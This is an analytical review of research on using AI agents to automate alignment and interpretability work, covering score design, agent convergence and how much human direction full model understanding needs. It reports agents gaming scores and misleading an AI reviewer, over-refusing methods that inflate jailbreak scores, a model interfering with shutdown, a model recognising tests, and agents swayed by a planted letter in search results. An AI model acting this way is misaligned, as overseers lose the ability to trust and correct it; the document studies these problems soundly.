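In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train a small model to behave better. Each attempt could use one GPU for about half an hour.

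The score combined three to five benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved, and then took the geometric mean:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

overall score = (closed(b₁) × closed(b₂) × … × closed(bₙ))^(1/n)

With a geometric mean, an agent can't make up for one bad result with several good ones. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 60% but an overall score of zero.

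For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, but it seems to be comparing the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

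Even a comparison between the best ideas gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers submitted a written proposal and couldn't test or revise it. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as direct.

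They also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. Thirty runs began with a researcher's proposal and 30 with whatever the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. But every team had read a survey of published research, which is full of human ideas. The result therefore shows only that agents with access to that research gained nothing measurable from one more proposal, not that human ideas are useless.

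### Why the two studies disagree

Starting points helped a lot in the first study but not in the second. The difference between a vague direction and a finished proposal probably explains much of this.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A vague direction | A researcher's full proposal |
| What the agents did with it | Developed their own ideas from it | Implemented it first, then tried to improve it |
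| Existing methods | Weak (0.23 at best) | Often effective, and summarised for every agent |
| Runs compared | One team with directions, one without | 30 with a proposal, 30 without |
| Effect on the score | Large improvement | None detected |

Another possible explanation is that the agents in the second study all received the same proposal, so it couldn't lead them to different methods. Chen and colleagues checked this on jailbreaks with 21 teams. In seven teams the agents had no proposal, in seven they shared one, and in seven each agent had a different one. The teams with different proposals started with more variety than those with a shared one (1.9 bits against 1.5), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were down to around 0.4 bits, which means nearly all the agents were using the same kind of method. The teams without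 a proposal finished slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Convergence may also have hurt results less in the second study because the agents converged on better methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts were versions of one published approach. If that approach is good, all five agents can work on improving it without missing much. In the first study, the familiar methods worked badly, so an agent had more to gain from trying others.

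Nobody has given the agents in the second study vague directions, so this explanation is untested. The evidence against detailed proposals is much stronger than the evidence for vague directions, which comes from two teams.

Requiring novelty had mixed results. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any method it considered too predictable. On power seeking, the score was about the same as before, but the model behaved much better in simulated conversations that the agents hadn't optimised for. On sycophancy, the score was higher, but the model behaved worse in those conversations.

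### Agents that pick the same project

Agents also converge when they choose what to study. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when 120 agents each picked an AI safety project, their choices were as spread out as an even split over about 60 projects, compared with about 890 when they used a weighted random draw.

An agent makes the draw by dividing the field into five to ten options and weighting each by how much promising work it contains. It then picks one with a random number generator and repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single project. Listing the options and choosing a favourite didn't clearly help, because copies of the same model tend to choose the same one.

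The improvement from 60 to 890 projects is about 15-fold, but it would only roughly double the number of different projects that a team of 120 agents covers. If the agents picked independently and evenly, they would cover about 52 of the 60 projects, or about 112 of the 890. The difference would be much larger with thousands of agents, which could never cover more than 60 projects in the first case.

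The draw also makes agents work on projects they consider less promising, and it is unknown how much this harms the research. If agents rank research proposals barely better than chance, as most did on TASTE, they lose little by not choosing their favourite, but a director with better judgement would lose more.

Fantl mainly wanted to get agents to adopt the draw by publishing a letter addressed to them. He tested about 50 versions by inserting a link to the letter into the search results of some 5,300 agents. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the procedure from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. This should worry anyone who plans to let agents choose their own projects, because without a human director, an agent's research direction may depend on which web page has the best title.

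### Can variety replace taste?

Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need research taste if they try enough different things. Their agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so human taste would have ruled out some good ideas. As further evidence that variety helps, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) reports that research agents do better when their ideas are more diverse.

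A simple calculation shows why this could work. If each idea has a probability p of succeeding and n agents try independent ideas, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If nine ideas each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61%. If the agents converge on two ideas, it falls to 19%. A person who could try only two ideas would need each to have a 38% chance of success to match the nine.

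This is consistent with the earlier estimate that a weak judge would need thousands of candidate questions to match a good one. That judge had to pick one question before anybody worked on it. These agents could try every idea and keep the one with the best score, which is possible only when experiments are quick. A training run in the first study took less than two hours.

Trying everything also requires a score that rarely approves a bad idea. Suppose every good idea passes, and a bad one passes with probability f. The chance that an idea that passes is good is then

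p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 5% and 10% of the ideas are good, 69% of those that pass are good. If the agents try many more ideas and only 1% are good, only 17% of those that pass are good. Taste then matters again, because somebody has to decide which successes to believe or which ideas not to try. Agents also raise f when they search for ways to pass, as those in the first study did.

That study can't separate the effect of variety from that of the researchers' taste, because the researchers supplied the starting points and presumably left out directions they thought were hopeless. A fair test would compare their list with a random one, but nobody seems to have done this. In the second study, the score kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly, so variety doesn't always matter much.

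Wen and colleagues also define taste by the results of the directions someone chooses. That is reasonable for problems whose outcomes can be graded. But when there is no agreed result to measure, deciding what would count as one also requires taste.

### Scoring an interpretability method

One of the agents' methods for the weak-to-strong problem used an interpretability tool to search the strong model's activations for a direction that separates truth from falsehood, without using any correct answers. The method then used this direction to decide which of the weak model's judgements to trust, and it had a PGR of 0.93. The agent would have received the same credit whether or not the direction represented truth, because the score measured only the strong model's accuracy.

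A 2025 proposal tries to design a score that rewards understanding more directly. It would reward an interpretability method for how much it speeds up predictions about a model on tasks that the method's developer has never seen. The process would work like this:

1. A research agent practises on some training tasks and develops a method.
2. The method analyses the model once and stores the results, which might be a dictionary of features. The computing cost of this step doesn't count.
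3. A second agent attempts hidden tasks, once without the stored results and once with them.
4. An evaluator compares the two attempts on accuracy and computing cost, and averages the improvement over all the hidden tasks. This average is the research agent's reward.
5. The research agent learns from the reward and tries again.

The reward is

R = average over hidden tasks t of Rₜ(p₁ − p₀, c₀ − c₁)

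where p is performance and c is computing cost, with 0 standing for the attempt without the method and 1 for the attempt with it. In the simplest version, Rₜ is

(p₁ − p₀) + λ(c₀ − c₁)

and λ is the number of points that one unit of computing is worth.

One possible task is to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's answers. Suppose the second agent gets 70% right using 1,000 units of computing without the method, and 75% right using 400 units with it. If λ is 0.01, the reward is 5 points for accuracy plus 6 for saved computing, or 11 in total. If λ is 0.001, the total is 5.6, and a slower but more accurate method might score higher. According to the proposal, λ might need very precise tuning, which could require too many resources.

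A good task has an answer that takes a lot of work to predict from the model's behaviour but little work to check, and knowledge of the model's internals should make it easier to predict. Other candidate tasks are estimating how well a model would do with the best possible prompt, and predicting which training example would improve it most. Finding the correct answer can take a lot of work the first time, because the evaluator can reuse it for every method. By the proposal's estimate, around 25 tasks would be enough. Another AI model can't act as the judge, because the research agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

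This design has two advantages over the scores that interpretability researchers have mostly used. It compares working with each method to working without it, a comparison that came late in the history of sparse autoencoders. It also makes no assumption about features or circuits, so a method based on a completely different framework could win. A better framework could therefore score higher even if no agent had set out to revise the old one.

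### Predictions without an explanation

A method could also win without explaining anything. Its stored results might be small networks that each predict one aspect of the model's behaviour. The proposal gives roughly this outcome a 25% chance, and gives another 15% to methods that search over the model's behaviour and beat interpretability on every task. It gives 35% to a partial account of the model in terms of something like circuits or features, 5% to a full one, and the remaining 20% to everything else. These are one person's guesses, but even this supporter of the idea sees only a 40% chance of a partial or full account.

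Penalising long interpretations might help, since a short description that predicts many things has to capture general structure. For pragmatic interpretability, a collection of predictors might be good enough anyway. Someone who wants to know which jailbreaks will work on a model may not care why they work.

The hidden tasks also limit what the methods learn to find. If all the tasks involve short texts, a method can score well without representing a goal that a model pursues over a much longer period. The proposal gives this as an example of a safety problem that its score might miss. The proposal also excludes conceptual problems, such as what it would mean for a model to accept correction, because nobody can define a measure for them in advance.

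The puzzle about English shows how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. One task could be to predict how much worse a model gets at each language when someone removes certain features. The predictions would be easy to check by removing those features, and a method that explained the English result should predict it. But a designer would probably include this task only if they already suspected that English was unusual. Without it, failing to explain the English result wouldn't lower a method's score.

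### People as designers of scores

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This seems right for problems whose outcomes can be graded. In the second study, one score guided about 150 attempts per problem, so each human decision directed many more attempts than it would have if a person had chosen every hypothesis.

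Agents also follow a score when it is flawed. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but made almost no progress on the wider problem. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap.

Agents working on jailbreaks could also raise their scores by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, which would make it much less useful. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this and rejected methods that refused too much. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so choosing by score alone would have favored the methods that refused too much.

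They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their test could not detect drops in instruction following smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered instruction following on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and still passed.

Designing such a score takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten problems, that comes to at least 2,000 items. People also have to keep watching the agents after they start, because in the first study, fixing one loophole often led the agents to another.

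Whoever designs the score still directs the research by deciding what counts as success, noticing when a high score is suspicious, and changing the measure when it turns out to reward the wrong thing. They no longer have to choose which hypothesis to test next, which saves a lot of work when the score is good but doesn't help when nobody knows how to write a good one.

### The return of the long task

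Searching for whole methods may require an agent that can handle long tasks, which the use of short tasks was meant to avoid for safety reasons. The 2025 proposal estimates that developing a new interpretability paradigm would take an agent capable of tasks that take a person between 40 and 1,000 hours, or between one working week and about half a year. Assuming that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days, the proposal gives a 66% chance that this becomes possible between 2027 and 2030. The range is wide partly because going from 40 to 1,000 hours takes more than four and a half doublings, or between 15 months and three years.

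An agent that pursued a better score for months would also have more opportunities to interfere with the scoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. However, Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the evaluation itself.

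Their own system suggests a safer way to run a long search. Each attempt began in a new session, and the agent knew about earlier attempts only from a memory file, the forum and the leaderboard. Another AI model had to approve the code before it ran. No single session needed a plan lasting days, but the team pursued one goal for up to 48 hours. The team might therefore still behave like the kind of agent Drexler wanted to avoid, but people can read the files that connect the sessions, and could edit or delete them.

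This worked because each attempt trained for about half an hour and received a score soon after. A new framework may need weeks of work before it predicts anything better than the old one, and it would score lower until then. Short-lived agents that follow the leaderboard would abandon it. A pipeline can keep such a project going only if it has an agent that will keep working for weeks despite low scores, or a person who tells the agents to ignore the score for a while.

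## Does full understanding of a model need more direction than people can give?

The answer depends on what full understanding means. No person could learn everything about a large model, even if agents did all the research. Agents might be able to write a complete description for other machines to use, and people could probably direct that work if the agents rarely needed help. A short theory of the model would require few human decisions, but agents are bad at making those decisions, and extra directors would hardly speed them up. Pragmatic interpretability avoids most of these limits, though it can't rule out dangers that nobody thinks to look for.

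### What full understanding could mean

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of that goal.

Full understanding could mean that a person can answer any question about the model without handing it to another system. One commenter on Gao's essay called this unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no human can hold it all. Even with plenty of time for each question, the person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model makes their answer wrong. The list of features alone would be too long to learn. If a model had 40 layers with 131,072 features each, spending one minute on every feature would take over 87,000 hours, or about 44 years of full-time work. Better direction of the research wouldn't shorten this, because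 the limit is how much one person can learn.

Full understanding could also mean a complete description of the model, of any length, that machines can query. A person who wanted to know whether the model represents being tested would ask an agent to look it up. The director would have to decide what counts as a correct entry and check that the agents' answers match the description. But a complete description may not be enough to answer the most important questions. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate between Neel Nanda and two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, the sceptics imagined a huge program that reproduces everything a model does and makes sense line by line. Its parts could still combine in an unforeseen way to produce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

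A short theory from which the model's behaviour follows would be easier to learn and use than a list of features. A commenter on the debate gave the example of an imaginary model that draws animals. Its early layers turn the request into 50 numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw using only those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find features for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one might add a feature for fat giraffes. These features could be labelled accurately without revealing how the model draws. Somebody who discovered the 50 numbers could make the model draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none.

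To find those numbers, a director would have to revise the framework and look for a different kind of unit instead of adding more animals to the list. There may also be no single short theory to find. Another commenter replied that a language model does a huge number of tasks and may use a different compact code for each.

### The case for the ambitious goal

Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal opinion, thinks full understanding would settle questions that a model's behaviour can't, such as whether the model is scheming. He compares it to a debugger, which lets a programmer quickly see which assumptions were false instead of printing a few values and guessing what went wrong. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

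A commenter who agreed with Gao added that partial methods may ultimately achieve less than full understanding. Suppose researchers find a signal that reveals deception and train the model until the signal disappears. The model may have learned to hide the signal and keep deceiving. Researchers who understood the mechanism could see what had gone wrong and correct the cause.

Gao says progress on the ambitious goal can also be measured. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can predict the feature's activations from the explanation, put the predictions into the model and see whether it performs worse. To test a circuit, they can disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones and should move to stricter ones as methods improve.

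Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a model works out which person in a sentence receives something. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand the result in a day. However, the team trained new models to have simple circuits, and Gao is guessing that the technique will extend to existing models. Even at a day per circuit, if a model had 10,000 such behaviours, one person would need about 40 years to understand them all.

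### The case for a pragmatic goal

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They found progress disappointing and now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. For each problem, they look for a proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards the real goal.

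The leading example from Google DeepMind's team is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers learned something important about the model while understanding very little of how it worked. If the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour, but the DeepMind team doesn't think this happened.

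Nanda and colleagues suspect that models have some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has mostly succeeded with the clear structure. They answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are giving up, because they have given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AI safe. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

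The usual reply is that people can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had even thought of the theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores end up prioritizing the scores. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to do it. But the team thinks too many researchers already prefer such work, and that its own approach can include ambitious methods if they help with real tasks.

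Much of this disagreement is about how many people should work on each goal. Cheap agents could change the answer, because a programme that looks hopeless for 20 researchers may be reasonable with enormous amounts of AI labour. One of Gao's supporters judges the ambitious agendas by whether they could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), rates ambitious interpretability as highly robust to deception by the model and automated interpretability as having low robustness. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that automating ambitious interpretability could reduce its robustness to deception, which is part of its appeal.

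### How much needs explaining

The messy rules would matter less if researchers could safely ignore them. To measure how much an explanation leaves out, researchers can replace part of a model with what the explanation predicts and calculate

share explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's error at predicting text, Lₑ is its error after the replacement, and L₀ is the error of a very simple baseline, such as one that uses only how common each word is.

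Greenblatt argued in the 2023 debate that an explanation may have to account for 98% or 99% of a model's improvement over a simple baseline. Most of that improvement comes from basic skills that weak models also have. For example, suppose the baseline has an error of 10, an older model 2.16 and a newer model 2. An explanation that accounted only for the older model's level of performance would still score (10 − 2.16)/(10 − 2), or 98%, while missing everything that made the newer model better. Greenblatt roughly estimated that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was this size.

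Nanda found this compelling but replied that much of the safety-relevant difference between two models may lie in a few crucial places. If so, researchers could focus on those and ignore most of the remaining error. He agreed that a method meant to list every feature and rule out a deceptive one would probably need to reach about 99.9%.

One attention head in GPT-2 Small stops the model from repeating certain words. When its explanation was published, the head was one of the best-explained parts of any language model. The explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version. Methods have improved since, but this shows how much work could remain after someone finds a sensible label for part of a model.

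### Cataloguing can run in parallel

Describing a model completely would take a lot of work explaining its parts one by one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, says that using models to interpret other models is probably the only way to make systems with trillions of parameters completely transparent.

The dictionary from the Portuguese project has 131,072 features for one layer. A person who took one minute to label each feature would need about 2,185 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If an agent labeled them instead and referred 0.1% to a person, who spent 30 minutes on each, that would leave 131 features and about 66 hours of human work. Ten people could finish it in a day, because none of them would have to wait for another's answer.

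This saving depends on the agent recognising its difficult cases, and a low referral rate can be a sign of overconfidence. If the agent mislabelled 2% of the features it didn't refer, the dictionary would contain about 2,600 wrong labels that no person had seen. GLM-5.2 dismissed its symptom feature's strong response to a healthy patient as negligible, so it probably wouldn't have referred that feature to anyone.

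Barez and colleagues suggest having experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%. For this one layer, that would be about 6,550 features. At 30 minutes each, the review would take almost 3,300 hours, longer than labelling every feature in the layer at a minute each.

A much smaller sample is enough to estimate how often the agent is wrong. The margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

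where p is the error rate and n is the number of labels checked. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checking 400 of them gives an estimate that is accurate to about three percentage points. This takes 200 hours whether the dictionary has a hundred thousand features or a hundred million, provided that people choose the sample at random.

But a sample of 400 would have only a 0.3% chance of including a particular dangerous feature in this dictionary. Ruling out such a feature requires checking every label, and people have to trust whoever or whatever does the checking.

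### How fast human labour can grow

If people are to keep directing this work as models grow, the human labour has to grow far more slowly than the network. A strict version of this condition says that it should stay constant or grow only with the logarithm of the network's size. For cataloguing,

human hours = N × s × t

where N is the number of features, s is the share referred to a person and t is the time each referral takes. The table starts from the example above, keeps t at 30 minutes and shows what happens if s changes in different ways.

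| Share referred to people | Hours for 131,072 features | 10 times as many | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each tenfold increase | 66 | 1,311 | 26,200 | 524,000 |
| Stays at 0.1% | 66 | 655 | 6,550 | 65,500 |
| Falls with the square root of N | 66 | 207 | 655 | 2,070 |
| Falls fast enough for logarithmic growth | 66 | 78 | 91 | 104 |

To meet the logarithmic condition with 1,000 times as many features, agents could refer only about one feature in 630,000 to people. Referring a constant 0.1% of features fails the condition, but it would take 65,500 hours, or about a year's work for 33 people, which a large AI company could easily afford. The logarithmic condition is therefore stricter than necessary for a single model. It matters more if companies keep releasing larger models and have to catalogue each one from scratch.

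Nobody seems to have measured whether the share falls, stays level or rises as models grow. It could fall because agents improve, or because models reuse the same structures. If one explanation covered thousands of similar features, a person could check it once instead of checking each feature. Gao hopes that fully understanding a model like GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about building an interpretable GPT-2.

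The share of cases that agents need help with could also rise if the number of messy cases grows faster than the number of clear ones. Google DeepMind's team reports that larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones missed, so the extra features aren't all minor variations on old ones. Sceptics in the 2023 debate doubted that bigger models would be easier to explain, though Gao's supporters can hope that such models have cleaner structure. Another researcher commented on that debate that explaining 99% of a behaviour with the methods of the time meant including a large part of the model in the circuit.

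Interactions between features may be a bigger problem than the features themselves. A layer with 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, and doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If agents referred only one pair in a million to people, and each took 30 minutes to review, that layer would require about 4,300 hours of human work. Agents could skip most pairs, which probably don't interact in any important way, but somebody would have to justify the rule for deciding which to skip.

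Cataloguing therefore doesn't clearly need more direction than people can give. Even if agents referred a constant share of cases to people, people could handle the referrals for quite large models. The bigger risk is that agents produce a catalogue with few referrals and many mistakes, or an accurate catalogue based on the wrong units.

### Theory can't be divided up so easily

Developing a theory takes far fewer human decisions than cataloguing does, but people may need the result of one decision before they can make the next. In the animal-drawing example, nobody could ask how the model uses its 50 numbers until somebody suspected that it didn't work with a list of animals.

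Suppose a theory requires 12 such decisions in a row. Each takes a director 20 hours, or half a week, and agents then need eight weeks to find out whether the decision was right. The director works for only 240 hours, but the project lasts 102 weeks. Agents that were ten times faster would cut the project to about 16 weeks, six of them spent on human decisions. A second director couldn't start on the last six decisions right away, because nobody would know yet what they were.

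Extra people and agents can still help by trying several answers at once at each stage. If each answer independently has a 25% chance of being right, trying one at a time takes four rounds per stage on average, while trying four at once takes about 1.5. This works only if the team can tell which answer succeeded and the four answers differ, but agents often propose similar ideas.

Eight weeks per decision may also be too optimistic. Researchers took roughly 18 months to reconsider sparse autoencoders, though earlier comparisons with simple methods could have shortened that time. If each decision took 18 months, 12 of them would take 18 years.

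Gao's plan follows a similar order, in which researchers would understand small models first and use what they learned on larger ones. One commenter proposed returning to one-layer models and understanding them fully before moving on to two layers and then four. Agents could do most of the work at each stage, but someone would still have to decide when the current model was understood well enough and whether its lessons applied to the next one.

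Counting the hours of direction that full understanding would take is therefore misleading on its own. A theory might need less human labour than labelling one layer and still take much longer, because it depends on a few people having the right idea at the right time. This dependence could slow full understanding, but would prevent it only if neither people nor agents ever had the idea.

### What the pragmatic goal asks of a director

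Researchers who pursue the pragmatic goal largely avoid the growth in human labour. The number of decisions depends on how many questions they ask, and there aren't necessarily ten times as many questions worth asking about a model with ten times as many features. The researchers who audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't have to label the features outside their audit.

Choosing the questions is still hard. Google DeepMind's team calls the choice of project one of the most important decisions a researcher makes. Success on a proxy task also has to reflect progress toward the real goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The person directing the research has to look for such gaps, as do the people who design scores for automated research.

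The team has guidelines that make the director's job easier. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with attempts to shut it down, the team read its reasoning and found that the instructions had confused it. The model always complied once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority. Agents could do this kind of work well, because they can test each explanation by changing the prompt and checking whether the model responds as predicted.

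In curiosity-driven research, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers then look for a task that would confirm what they have found, and usually move on if there isn't one. This rule is meant for people, who tend to persist with bad ideas for too long. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up too soon, abandoning their most ambitious targets within about ten hours. A director of agents might need to set a minimum time as well as a maximum.

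Some pragmatic successes also began without a task. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not very helpful for reaching it. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a model's "assistant" character is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They needed that direction before they could test whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team thinks this approach suits researchers with excellent taste and early access to new models, and advises most others to be more cautious. A director who relied on agents would have to supply that taste, since agents haven't yet shown they have it.

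A few well-chosen questions also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The team still uses sparse autoencoders to look for unexpected things inside models, and agents could do far more of this than people. But exploring a model without a particular question produces a long list of oddities, and a person then has to decide which deserve two weeks of work.
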